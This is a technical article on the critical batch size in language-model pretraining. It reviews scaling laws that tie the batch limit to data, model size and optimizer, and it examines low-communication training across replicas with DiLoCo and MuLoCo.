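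Aach and colleagues equate their 50% threshold with McCandlish and colleagues' definition of B_crit. But if they calculated it the same way as their 20% threshold, it is the batch size that needs 1.5 times the data, which is half of B_crit. This 50% overhead is easy to confuse with 50% efficiency, which means twice the data. For language models, the noise scale would then fall even further short of the full B_crit than it does of their threshold.

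Their choice of reference batch also affects the B_crit implied by a reported limit. To save time, they skipped the three smallest batch sizes for their two largest language models, which made the reference batch 262,000 tokens for those models, compared with 33,000 for the others. By the formula above, a reported limit of 1 million tokens would mean a B_crit of 3.4 million for the two largest models and 4.8 million for the others.

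Most runs used a single random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. When the researchers repeated the classifier runs with a second seed, the noise scale hardly changed, but the critical batch size changed by a small factor, mostly at the lowest losses. Part of the mismatch between the noise scale and the critical batch size may therefore come from error in measuring the critical batch size directly.

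### Branching from a saved model

Merrill and colleagues wanted to measure the critical batch size directly, without a full training run for every batch size. They used OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions, or checkpoints, of each model. From one checkpoint, they launched several copies of the run with different batch sizes and trained each copy on 2 billion tokens. Each copy's learning rate was proportional to the square root of its batch size. They defined the critical batch size at that checkpoint as the largest batch size whose final loss was within 0.01 of the final loss for every smaller batch size.

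The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters gave similar curves. At face value, 16.8 million tokens is far above the roughly one million in Aach and colleagues' experiments, even after allowing for the factor of five. Some of the difference may come from training length, since the OLMo checkpoints had been trained on far more data.

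The test itself probably explains much of the rest. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they set the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily and that a longer trial might give larger values. The test has a more serious problem late in training, when 2 billion tokens hardly change the loss. If doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.05, going from 500 billion to 502 billion tokens lowers it by about 0.0003. A copy that learned nothing would pass, provided its loss did not rise. At that stage the method can detect batch sizes that, with their higher learning rates, disturb training, but not ones that waste data. This supports the view of Aach and colleagues that the method measures something closer to a maximum stable batch size. The plateau at 16.8 million tokens is therefore weak evidence about how many clusters could work efficiently on such a model.

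### Raising the batch size during a run

Merrill and colleagues also tested batch size warmup, which means enlarging the batch as the limit grows. They tested it in full runs, which provide stronger evidence than the branching. They trained the model with 1 billion parameters on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. The warmup run began with batches of 4.2 million tokens and doubled them after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Two other runs used a fixed batch size, one the smallest of these sizes and the other the largest.

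| Run | Batch size, in millions of tokens | Steps saved | Final training loss | Error on test questions, in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 4.2 | none | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Warmup | 4.2, then 8.4, then 16.8 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| Large batch | 16.8 | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The warmup run reached a slightly lower loss than the small-batch run in 43% fewer steps. However, the small-batch run scored best on test questions and the large-batch run worst. Merrill and colleagues caution that such effects are hard to measure precisely. With only one run of each kind, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

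The large-batch run used the largest batch from the start, when the limit measured by the branching test was near zero. Yet its final loss was only 0.002 above that of the small-batch run, well within the tolerance of 0.01 that the same researchers used to define the limit. For a developer who cares mainly about speed, that difference is minor compared with a 75% cut in steps. Exceeding the limit early in training seems to do little lasting harm in a run of this length.

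Warmup also makes a divided run less efficient. The first 168 billion tokens were a quarter of the data but took about 45% of the steps, roughly 40,000 out of 89,000. If each cluster has a fixed share of the batch, three quarters of the clusters sit idle during that time. A developer could instead give every cluster a smaller share, but then exchanging gradients would take up more of each step.

Zhou and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with a batch that grew from 2 million to 4, 5 and then 6 million tokens, at intervals of 125 billion tokens. Its training loss was consistently lower than with a constant batch of 4 million tokens. But over the first 500 billion tokens, the growing batch took about 140,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for the constant batch. The result is evidence that a growing batch can make better use of data, but it does not show that one can shorten a run.

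### Large batches on a few machines

Most of the recent experiments ran on very little hardware. Merrill and colleagues ran the branches of their smaller model on a single machine with H100 chips and those of their larger model on eight machines. Aach and colleagues used four or eight chips per run. A small group of chips can handle a large batch through gradient accumulation, which means processing the batch in pieces, adding up the gradients and updating the model only at the end. Zhang and colleagues used this method too.

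One machine is a fair substitute for many clusters when measuring the batch limit, because the sum of the gradients is the same, apart from rounding, whether one machine computes the pieces in turn or a hundred clusters compute them at once. But the experiments measure training in steps rather than hours, so they don't capture synchronisation time or the effects of clusters that fail or run at different speeds. Shallue and colleagues likewise assumed ideal hardware, on which a step takes equally long at any batch size. A real run split across clusters would stop getting faster at or below the number of clusters that these results imply.

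A bigger obstacle is that the experiments are much smaller than the largest training runs. The largest model in the direct tests has 7 billion parameters, and the full runs with different batch sizes stop at 1 billion parameters and 658 billion tokens. The largest batch in the branching experiments was 34 million tokens, while the DeepSeek model mentioned earlier trained on about 14 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million. Training a model of that size at six batch sizes, with several learning rates for each, would take dozens of times as much compute as training it once, so researchers have to extrapolate the critical batch size for the largest runs from smaller ones.

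## How the limit grows with data, model size and optimizer

To forecast the limit for the largest runs, researchers need a scaling law, an equation they fit to small runs and then apply to larger ones. The first such law related the critical batch size to the loss a model reaches. Later experiments relate it to the amount of training data instead, which considerably changes the forecast for large runs.

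### An early law based on loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size in some of the runs and arrived at

B_crit ≈ 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/0.21) tokens,

where L is the loss. The limit doubles each time the loss falls by about 13.5%. A loss of 3 gives a limit of 1.1 million tokens and a loss of 2 gives 7.4 million. For the largest models they could train, the limit at the end of training was 1 to 2 million tokens. Model size and data matter in this law only through the loss, so a small model with a lot of training data and a large model with little should have the same limit if they predict text equally well.

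Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how best to use a growing compute budget, C. They concluded that batch size should grow as C^0.24 and the number of steps only as C^0.03. With a thousand times as much compute, a run would use batches about five times as large but only 23% more steps. On this forecast, developers could handle nearly all the growth in training data by adding machines.

Kaplan and colleagues' forecast for batch size has proved more accurate than their forecast for data, which they expected to grow only as C^0.27. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that data and model size should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, now known as the Chinchilla rule, so data grows as C^0.5. If the critical batch size grows as the 0.47 power of data, as later work suggests, it grows as C^0.235, almost exactly as Kaplan and colleagues predicted. But the number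 of steps then grows as C^0.265, so a thousand times as much compute means about six times as many steps.

### Separating data from model size

Under the Chinchilla rule, larger models also train on more data, so it is hard to tell whether model size or data raises the limit. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues trained five models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on a large collection of web pages called C4, using batches of 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens. For each model, the target was the loss reached with batches of 131,000 tokens after training on about 20 tokens per parameter. They then counted the steps that other batch sizes needed to reach that target.

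Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which requires choosing the run's length in advance. Zhang and colleagues could not choose the length in advance because they wanted to measure it. They instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the model's parameters, which smooths out noise much as a falling learning rate does. In tests on a model with 151 million parameters, this worked about as well as a standard schedule.

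For each model they fitted the number of steps as a + b/B, which is the trade-off formula with a as S_min and b as E_min. Their published values of a and b give the following limits:

| Parameters | Data, in billions of tokens | S_min | B_20, in millions of tokens | B_crit, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 | 1,294 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| 151 million | 3.1 | 1,752 | 0.49 | 1.7 |
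| 302 million | 6.1 | 2,095 | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| 604 million | 12.3 | 2,460 | 0.97 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 | 3,897 | 1.30 | 5.7 |

Two further experiments varied model size and data separately. When models with 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters each trained to the loss they reached with 3.1 billion tokens, B_20 grew only as N^0.087, or about 20% for eight times as many parameters. When the model with 302 million parameters trained on 0.28 to 4 times its usual amount of data, B_20 rose about as fast as in the table. Enlarging a model by adding layers had the same effect on B_20 as widening them, and passages of 512 to 4,096 tokens gave similar results.

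Zhang and colleagues summarize the effect of data as

B_20 ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47.

With both quantities in tokens, the formula is B_20 ≈ 17.8 × D^0.47, so ten times as much data roughly triples the limit. This conversion assumes that the original formula takes D in millions of tokens and gives B_20 in sequences of 512 tokens, which matches the paper's forecast of 2,833 sequences for 30 billion tokens. The caption beside the paper's forecasts gives D in billions of tokens, but the formula would then put B_20 at only 113 sequences.

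This exponent describes B_20 and may be too low for B_crit. The reference batch adds a fixed 157,000 tokens to B_20. That is 41% of B_20 for the smallest model but only 12% for the largest, so B_20 grows more slowly than B_crit. The B_crit values in the table grow as about D^0.62 overall and D^0.52 over the last two doublings of data. Five noisy points are not enough to determine the exponent, especially as the researchers tuned most training settings on a single small model. The paper also gives exponents of 0.48 and 0.44 for tolerances of 10% and 50%, but those fits put the limit at almost the same batch size as the 20% fit, which is hard to reconcile with the trade-off formula.

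### Why more data raises the limit

Zhang and colleagues give a separate theoretical argument for each finding. The one for model size uses a known property of very wide networks. If developers scale the starting parameters and learning rates in the right way, training approaches a fixed course as the network gets wider. Two sufficiently wide networks trained on the same batches in the same order then have almost the same loss at every step. This holds at any batch size, so the relation between batch size and steps also stops changing as width grows. The theorem covers plain gradient descent and does not give the width at which this happens. If the limit kept growing as N^0.087, a model a thousand times larger would have a limit 1.8 times as high.

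The argument that the limit grows with data uses linear regression, trained by plain gradient descent that uses each of D examples once, with a constant learning rate ε and batch size B. Part of the final error is left over from the starting point, and the rest comes from noise in the examples. Both parts depend on ε and B only through the ratio ε/B. A higher ratio moves the model further from its starting point by the end of the run but also increases the error from noise. With more data, the model can move the same distance at a lower ratio, so the best ratio falls as D grows.

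To finish in as few steps as possible, the developer wants the largest batch that keeps ε/B at its best value. This means using the largest learning rate that does not make training diverge, and that maximum does not depend on D. As the best ratio falls, the largest suitable batch therefore grows:

B ∝ D^(1 − a/min(b, 2a + 1)).

Here a measures how quickly the variation in the inputs declines from one direction to the next, and b measures how quickly the useful signal declines. If b is no larger than a, the best batch size is one example, regardless of the amount of data. Otherwise the exponent lies between 0 and 2/3, although the paper's informal summary gives the upper end as 1/2. An exponent of 0.47 requires b to be about 1.9 times a. The theory explains why the limit could grow more slowly than the data, but the exponent has to be measured in experiments.

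Real runs use the final parameters, not an average over the whole run, and they usually lower the learning rate at the end. Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026) analyse this setting in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*, using a simplified regression problem in which each example carries information about only one direction. Up to a critical batch size, the final error depends only on the total number of examples, provided the learning rate rises with the batch size. At the critical batch size, raising the learning rate further would make training unstable. In one of the two cases they study, their formulas imply that the critical batch size grows with data as in Zhang and colleagues' result. They call their critical batch size a heuristic because their approximations assume a small learning rate, but the learning rate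 near that batch size is large.

### Tests with more models

*Power Lines*, by researchers at the chip company Cerebras, draws on about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. The amount of data ranged from 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The training was closer to normal practice than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with AdamW, tuned weight decay and a learning rate that fell to zero. For each batch size, the researchers trained models on several amounts of data and fitted a curve of loss against data. From these curves they read off how much data each batch size would need to reach a given loss. The trade-off formula then gave B_crit, which followed

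B_crit ≈ 0.0471 × E_min^0.462

in sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 96 × E_min^0.462 in tokens.

The researchers also tested the older law by plotting B_crit against loss, but no single curve fitted all the points. The points for each model size lay roughly along their own line, and these lines were parallel. A limit that depends on the amount of data would produce this pattern, because a larger model reaches a given loss with less data.

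Earlier experiments with BERT, a language model from 2018, give the law some outside support. BERT trained on about 85 billion tokens, and *Power Lines* estimates a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for that amount of data. Another group later retrained BERT with LAMB, an optimizer designed for large batches, and cut the training time from three days to 76 minutes. It saw no further speedup when it doubled the batch from 8.4 million tokens, below the estimate, to 16.8 million, above it.

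The two laws agree well for the amounts of data researchers have tested. At 100 billion tokens, five times Zhang and colleagues' B_20 is about 13 million tokens, and the *Power Lines* formula gives 11.6 million. (In its own comparison, *Power Lines* uses tokens for both quantities in Zhang and colleagues' formula, which overstates B_20 by about 30%.) The agreement is more convincing because the datasets, learning rate schedules and measuring methods all differed. However, the exponent of 0.462 comes only from the smaller *Power Lines* runs. A fit to all the runs gives 0.49 to 0.53, partly because the smallest models had lower limits than expected when trained on very large amounts of data per parameter.

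The same pattern appears in models that fill in hidden pieces of text, images and audio. In *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models*, Bethune, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of training steps that did not waste data. With 13 billion tokens, this number was the same for every model size. For a model with 320 million parameters, it rose less than proportionally with the amount of data, so the critical batch size rose too. They warn that developers cannot keep adding GPUs in proportion to the data forever.

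*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* takes another approach and models the loss directly. Its three-term law is

L = E + c₁/N^α + c₂/B^β + c₃/S^γ,

where the constants come from a fit to 246 results, each the best of several learning rates. For a fixed amount of data, a small batch makes the term in B large and a large batch makes the term in S large. The lowest loss comes in between, at a batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. This optimal batch size is smaller than the critical one, because exceeding it wastes little data at first. A batch about twice the optimal size wastes roughly 5% of the compute.

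The three-term law also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' finding that model size hardly affects the critical batch size. This is only weak support, because the equation has no term in which model size and batch size interact. The fit sets E close to zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text with almost no error.

The three-term law conflicts with others on how fast the optimal batch grows with training tokens. Its exponent is 0.566, compared with 0.383 in *Power Lines* and 0.688 in a law that DeepSeek published in 2024. At 100 billion tokens, near the data used to fit them, the three laws give fairly similar optimal batches of 1.1 million, 1.0 million and 3.2 million tokens, respectively. At 15 trillion tokens, the scale of the largest runs, they give 19 million, 7 million and 100 million, so the highest estimate is 14 times the lowest.

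### Extrapolating to trillions of tokens

The table below applies both critical batch size laws to much larger runs. It lists the amount of data that an efficient small-batch run would need. Zhang and colleagues measured the limit in runs of up to 24.6 billion tokens, and *Power Lines* tried more than two batch sizes only in runs of up to about 140 billion tokens.

| Data, in trillions of tokens | B_20 from Zhang and colleagues | B_crit, as five times that B_20 | Times beyond their data | B_crit from *Power Lines* | Times beyond its data |
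|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 million | 39 million | 41 | 34 million | 7 |
| 15 | 28 million | 138 million | 610 | 118 million | 110 |
| 50 | 49 million | 244 million | 2,000 | 206 million | 360 |

The two laws stay within 20% of each other even at 50 trillion tokens, but this is little evidence that they are accurate, because their exponents are almost the same. A small change in the exponent makes a large difference when extrapolating this far. If the *Power Lines* law kept its value at 10 billion tokens but had an exponent of 0.526, the top of the range for all its runs, B_crit at 15 trillion tokens would be about 190 million tokens instead of 118 million. Extrapolating the B_crit values from Zhang and colleagues' five models in proportion to D^0.62 would give about 300 million.

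The three-term law also suggests higher limits. At 15 trillion tokens, its rule of thumb allows a batch of about 38 million tokens for 5% more compute, whereas under Zhang and colleagues' formula a batch of 28 million already requires 20% more data. The smallest *Power Lines* models suggest lower limits, as does the plateau at 16.8 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues found by branching from saved models, though that test did not reliably show how much data was wasted. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, a working range of 100 to 300 million tokens for B_crit seems reasonable. None of these experiments rules out a change in the trend between 140 billion and 15 trillion tokens.

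### Why larger runs still take more steps

If the batch can grow only as D^0.47, where D is the amount of training data, the number of steps grows as D^0.53. Ten times as much data then allows a batch about three times as large and requires about 3.4 times as many steps.

At the B_crit values from Zhang and colleagues' law, matching 1 trillion tokens of small-batch training takes about 52,000 steps. Matching 15 trillion tokens takes about 217,000 steps, and matching 50 trillion takes about 410,000. These counts include the steps for the extra data that training at B_crit requires. At 10 seconds per step, the three runs last about 6, 25 and 47 days. They would take about three times as long at B_20.

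A developer with a fixed deadline therefore cannot double the training data just by doubling the number of clusters. If each step takes equally long, doubling the training time allows about 3.7 times as much data, because the longer run can also use almost twice as many clusters efficiently.

This assumes that the model stays the same size. A larger model needs more computation per token, so a cluster of fixed size takes longer to process its share of the batch, while the limit on the batch hardly rises. According to *Power Lines*, if the time per step is proportional to model size, developers can sometimes reach a given loss faster by training a smaller model than the Chinchilla rule recommends on more data. The smaller model processes each token faster, and the extra data raises the critical batch size. In actual runs with large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens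 per parameter offered better combinations of loss, compute and time than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

The result reverses if a larger model takes no longer per step, which would require spreading each replica over more chips without adding time. For clusters of fixed size that each hold one replica, it is more realistic to assume that step time grows in proportion to model size. Smaller models also fit more easily in a small cluster's memory. The batch limit is therefore less restrictive for a developer willing to train a smaller model for longer, although that model still needs more steps as its data grows.

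### Optimizers and mixture-of-experts models

All the critical batch size laws above come from models trained with Adam or a close relative. B_crit is the minimum data needed (E_min) divided by the minimum number of steps (S_min), so a different optimizer changes it only by changing that ratio. Halving the minimum number of steps without changing the minimum data doubles B_crit, while halving both shortens training at every batch size but leaves B_crit unchanged. Momentum and preconditioning mostly reduce steps rather than data, so they help most with large batches.

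Zhang and colleagues varied the momentum in Adam. With batches of 33,000 tokens, training without momentum took only slightly more steps than training with it, but the gap widened as the batch grew. Once there was enough momentum, its exact value mattered little. Weight decay had almost no effect on the critical batch size.

For Muon, the best evidence here comes from comparing two studies that used the same dataset, SlimPajama. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* trained a model with 208 million parameters on 10.4 billion tokens, using a variant of Muon that holds the size of each weight matrix constant. Batches of 2 million tokens raised the loss by at most 0.004. *Power Lines* trained a model with 610 million parameters on 12.1 billion tokens with AdamW. That model's loss was lowest, at 2.563, with batches of about 0.5 million tokens, and rose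 to 2.592 with batches of about 2 million. This increase of 0.029 is about seven times the maximum increase with Muon.

The studies used different models, passage lengths and learning rate schedules, and the Muon study has no AdamW runs with varied batch sizes as a control. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference is due to the optimizer. It still suggests that the extrapolated limits, which describe Adam, may be too low for developers who use Muon. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* also notes that Muon allows larger batches, but leaves a fit for Muon to future work.

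There is even less evidence on SOAP, which applies Adam's rescaling in a rotated set of directions. None of these scaling studies measures how much SOAP would change the critical batch size. *Power Lines* suggests that its method for choosing weight decay would carry over to SOAP, but all its runs used AdamW.

The evidence has a similar gap for mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest language models. The Muon study trained such models with up to 22.9 billion parameters in total, but kept the batch at 2 million tokens. The developers of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from China, reported studying the optimal batch size for both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models, but according to *Power Lines* they gave no details.

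If the limit depends on data and hardly at all on model size, the laws for ordinary models should carry over fairly well to mixture-of-experts models. The limit could be higher, though, because each expert sees only some of the tokens in a batch. In a model that uses an eighth of its experts for each token, an expert sees an eighth of the tokens on average. Its gradient is therefore noisier than that of a layer that sees every token, and a larger batch would do more to reduce the noise. Testing this would require runs that vary the batch size and the share of active experts separately.

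## Experiments with replicas that synchronise rarely

The scaling laws for the critical batch size come from training in which all replicas combine their gradients after every step. Local-update training lets each replica take tens or hundreds of steps alone, which reduces the traffic on the links between clusters. Its effect on the batch limit is harder to predict, because the replicas' weights diverge between exchanges and each replica trains on its own small batches.

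### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method from 2023 for training one model across several data centres. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it as a loop:

1. All M replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H steps alone on its own share of the data, usually with AdamW. These are the inner steps. (H is the standard symbol here and has nothing to do with the Hessian.)
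3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives a difference Δ_m = θ − θ_m. The replicas exchange these differences and compute their average, Δ.
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. Every replica receives the new θ and the loop starts again.

The outer optimizer is usually gradient descent with Nesterov momentum:

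u ← μu + ηΔ
θ ← θ − μu − ηΔ

Here u is the accumulated momentum, μ sets how much of it carries over, and η is the outer learning rate. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new parameters are the average of the replicas' parameters. Momentum gives much better models than this averaging.

DiLoCo needs much less communication than ordinary data-parallel training. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a 10-billion-parameter model needed links of 184 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 80% of the time, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 6.2 gigabits per second.

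When replicas synchronise rarely, "batch size" can mean several things. The local batch, b, is the number of tokens one replica uses in one inner step. The global batch, B = M × b, is the total across all M replicas. If the replicas synchronise every H steps, they process H × B tokens between exchanges. In one run described below, 16 replicas each used local batches of 0.26 million tokens, for a global batch of 4.2 million, and synchronised every 30 steps. They therefore processed 126 million tokens between exchanges.

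The number of steps in a run still depends on the global batch. The run on 305 billion tokens took about 73,000 inner steps, and synchronising less often would not have reduced the number of steps. To finish in fewer steps, a developer has to give each replica more tokens per step or add replicas.

Adding replicas must eventually stop helping, for the same reason that enlarging an ordinary batch does. Each Δ_m is a noisy sample of how far H inner steps move the model, and averaging can only remove the noise. DiLoCo therefore also has a minimum number of steps, but finding that number requires experiments.

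### One to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with H = 30. For each model size and number of replicas, they searched for the best inner learning rate, outer learning rate and global batch size. The table gives the change in loss compared with data-parallel training, with both methods at their best settings.

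| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Adding replicas raises the loss, but by less in larger models. The pattern held when the researchers trained larger models with settings predicted from these runs. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas reached a loss of 2.086, slightly better than the 2.090 of data-parallel training, and four replicas reached 2.096. They did not try eight replicas at that size.

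Loss falls slowly with compute, so a 1.1% penalty in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. According to Charles and colleagues' scaling law for data-parallel training, an ordinary run would need about 80% of the compute to match the loss of the eight-replica model with 2.4 billion parameters.

DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data-parallel training. As the global batch grew, DiLoCo began to outperform data-parallel training, first with two replicas, then with four, and eventually with eight. Across all the runs, the global batch with the lowest loss grew as M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas. Going from one replica to eight therefore doubles the best global batch, and each replica's batch is a quarter the size of the single replica's. At those batch sizes, eight clusters finish in about half as many steps as one. Larger local batches let them finish sooner, but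 at a higher loss.

Some of this tolerance appears even when the run is not split. With a single replica, DiLoCo has nothing to average and is just AdamW with an extra momentum update every 30 steps. This version beat data-parallel training at every model size, and doubling or quadrupling its batch did little harm. Extrapolated to 10 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues' fits give a best batch for a single replica that is 2.1 times the best batch for data-parallel training, and 4.6 times for four replicas. A developer with one large cluster could therefore get about half of the four-replica gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

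Studies disagree about how rarely replicas can synchronise. Charles and colleagues tried H from 1 to 300. The loss was worst at H = 1 and otherwise rose with H, but more slowly in larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite trend with model size. H = 1,000 had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model also trained on a different and much smaller dataset, so model size may not explain the difference. In short runs of 10 billion tokens, DiLoCo's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose from 18.65 at H = 100 to 28.17 at H = 1,000.

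### Sixteen replicas with Muon

MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon instead of AdamW for the inner steps. Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *MuLoCo*, with more than 2,200 training runs using 1 to 16 replicas and H = 30. They tuned models with 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, then trained six 15-billion-parameter models with settings extrapolated from the smaller ones. The table compares each method with data-parallel training using the same optimizer.

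| Parameters | DiLoCo, 8 replicas | DiLoCo, 16 replicas | MuLoCo, 8 replicas | MuLoCo, 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | +2.8% | +5.3% | +1.7% | +3.1% |
| 914 million | +1.6% | +3.4% | +1.0% | +1.9% |
| 3.1 billion | +1.7% | +3.3% | +1.3% | +1.7% |

With 16 replicas, Muon roughly halves the penalty, but the penalty is still considerable at 3.1 billion parameters. According to the study's scaling laws, data-parallel training could match the loss of 16-replica DiLoCo with a little under half its compute, and that of 16-replica MuLoCo with about two thirds of its compute. The penalty with 16 replicas is smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, as Charles and colleagues found for smaller numbers of replicas. With eight replicas, however, the penalty did not fall steadily as models grew, and Thérien and colleagues are unsure why.

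The best global batch size again grew more slowly than the number of replicas. For a model with 3.1 billion parameters, going from 1 to 16 replicas raised the best size fourfold for DiLoCo, to 2.1 million tokens, and eightfold for MuLoCo, to 4.2 million.

Thérien and colleagues also measured a critical batch size, which they define as the largest batch whose loss is within 1% of the best. A data-parallel run at this model size would need about 28% more compute to make up a 1% difference in loss, so their definition is closer to B_20 than to B_crit. At 3.1 billion parameters, MuLoCo's critical batch size was 2 to 4 times DiLoCo's. MuLoCo performed well at batch sizes up to about 8 million tokens, roughly four times the B_20 that Zhang and colleagues' law gives for the same amount of data. Part of this advantage comes from Muon, which also works well with large batches in ordinary training.

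The largest combined batch that worked well was about 8 million tokens for every number of replicas from 1 to 16. This is the most direct evidence that rare synchronisation does not remove the batch limit. With 16 replicas, each could use about 0.5 million tokens. If the same limit held for 32 replicas, each could use only about 0.25 million.

With a single replica, the critical batch size grew as D^0.92 for MuLoCo and D^0.47 for DiLoCo, where D is the amount of training data. If MuLoCo's trend continued, training on ten times as much data at the critical batch size would take only about 20% more steps. But the fit covers only 3 to 61 billion tokens and uses batch sizes spaced a factor of two apart. Thérien and colleagues did not try enough batch sizes to fit a law for several replicas, so the result is weak evidence about how many clusters could share a run.

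### The runs with 15 billion parameters

The largest models trained on 305 billion tokens each. The paper publishes two slightly different sets of final losses, and the table gives both. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

| Method | Replicas | Global batch, in millions of tokens | Steps | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW | – | 2.1 | 145,000 | 1.887 or 1.901 | 66.2% |
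| Data-parallel Muon | – | 4.2 | 73,000 | 1.864 or 1.875 | 66.8% |
| DiLoCo | 1 | 1.0 | 290,000 | 1.891 or 1.877 | 66.9% |
| DiLoCo | 16 | 4.2 | 73,000 | 1.906 or 1.910 | 65.7% |
| MuLoCo | 1 | 16.8 | 18,000 | 1.884 or 1.878 | 67.0% |
| MuLoCo | 16 | 8.4 | 36,000 | 1.917 or 1.902 | 65.9% |

The single-replica run used the batch of 16.8 million tokens. The 16-replica MuLoCo run used half that batch, took twice as many steps and ended with a higher loss and an accuracy about one percentage point lower. One set of losses puts 16-replica MuLoCo ahead of 16-replica DiLoCo and the other puts it behind, so the runs do not confirm Muon's advantage in loss at this scale. MuLoCo did reach a similar result in half as many steps.

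Thérien and colleagues extrapolated the best batch size for each method from smaller models and rounded it to a power of two, so these figures are not measured limits. For single-replica MuLoCo, they later found that the extrapolation had relied on a misleading result at 3.1 billion parameters, and that 16.8 million was probably nearer the critical batch size than the best batch size. Training with sixteen replicas might also have worked with a larger batch, but nobody tuned these runs to check.

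Splitting the run saves time when links are slow. Thérien and colleagues estimated training times assuming that the number of chips grows with the batch. At 10 gigabits per second, MuLoCo would take 18 hours with 16 replicas and 126 hours with one, since the chips in a single replica must exchange gradients at every step. At 6,400 gigabits per second, it would take 9.9 hours with 16 replicas and 5.2 hours with one. A developer with fast links throughout would therefore have little reason to split the run.

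### Why extra replicas lower quality

A developer who adds replicas can keep the global batch fixed and divide it into smaller shares, so the number of steps stays the same. Alternatively, the developer can keep the local batch fixed, so the global batch grows and the run takes fewer steps.

Dividing a fixed batch among replicas makes each replica's gradients noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified DiLoCo without outer momentum and finds that several replicas produce more noise than one when the global batch and learning rates are the same. In *LACCO* (2026), training a model with 134 million parameters using DiLoCo gave a loss of 2.941 with 2 replicas, 2.961 with 4, 3.029 with 8 and 3.143 with 16. The other settings stayed constant, which probably exaggerates the damage, since the best learning rates change with the number of replicas.

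*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the loss of quality to what the inner optimizer does before the replicas average their work. AdamW rescales each parameter's update using running statistics, which each replica has to estimate from its own small batches. Rescaling before averaging also gives a different result from averaging first. For example, suppose two replicas using sign descent have gradients of +3 and −1 for some parameter. A data-parallel run would average these to +1 and move the parameter one unit. If each replica takes the sign of its own gradient first, the two moves cancel.

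Muon may suffer less from this because its steps all have nearly the same length and so count about equally in the average. AdamW's steps vary much more from replica to replica. Thérien and colleagues resumed training from saved models with 2 to 16 replicas and compared the averaged difference with the one a single replica produced. The two pointed in more similar directions with Muon than with AdamW, and the similarity fell more slowly as replicas were added. They present this as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of it.

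Keeping the local batch fixed avoids the extra noise. In the simplified model, adding replicas in this way always helps, but that result compares runs with the same number of steps, so each new replica uses additional data. With a fixed amount of data, as *DistP* (2026) points out, adding replicas leaves fewer tokens for each, and the gradients inside each replica are as noisy as before. Each replica therefore takes fewer steps with no improvement in its gradients. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tested two ways of going from 8 to 16 replicas. Doubling the global batch, which kept the local batch fixed, kept the chips busier but gave somewhat worse perplexity than dividing the old global batch among more replicas.

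*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) looked for ways to keep the benefits of small-batch noise in large-batch training that goes over the same data several times. Local-update training was the only approach that looked promising, and DiLoCo did better than simply averaging the replicas' parameters. DiLoCo could therefore be more attractive to a developer who is short of data.

### Replicas that do not wait for one another

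Ordinary DiLoCo makes every replica wait for the slowest one at each exchange. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that wait. The system divides the parameters into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step. A central program combines the fragment from whichever replicas have reported, giving more weight to those that have processed more tokens, while the other replicas keep training.

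The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, using different numbers of replicas. The scores are averages over tests on text and images.

| Replicas | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 55.1 | 38.2 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 55.9 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 16 | 54.5 | 33.6 |

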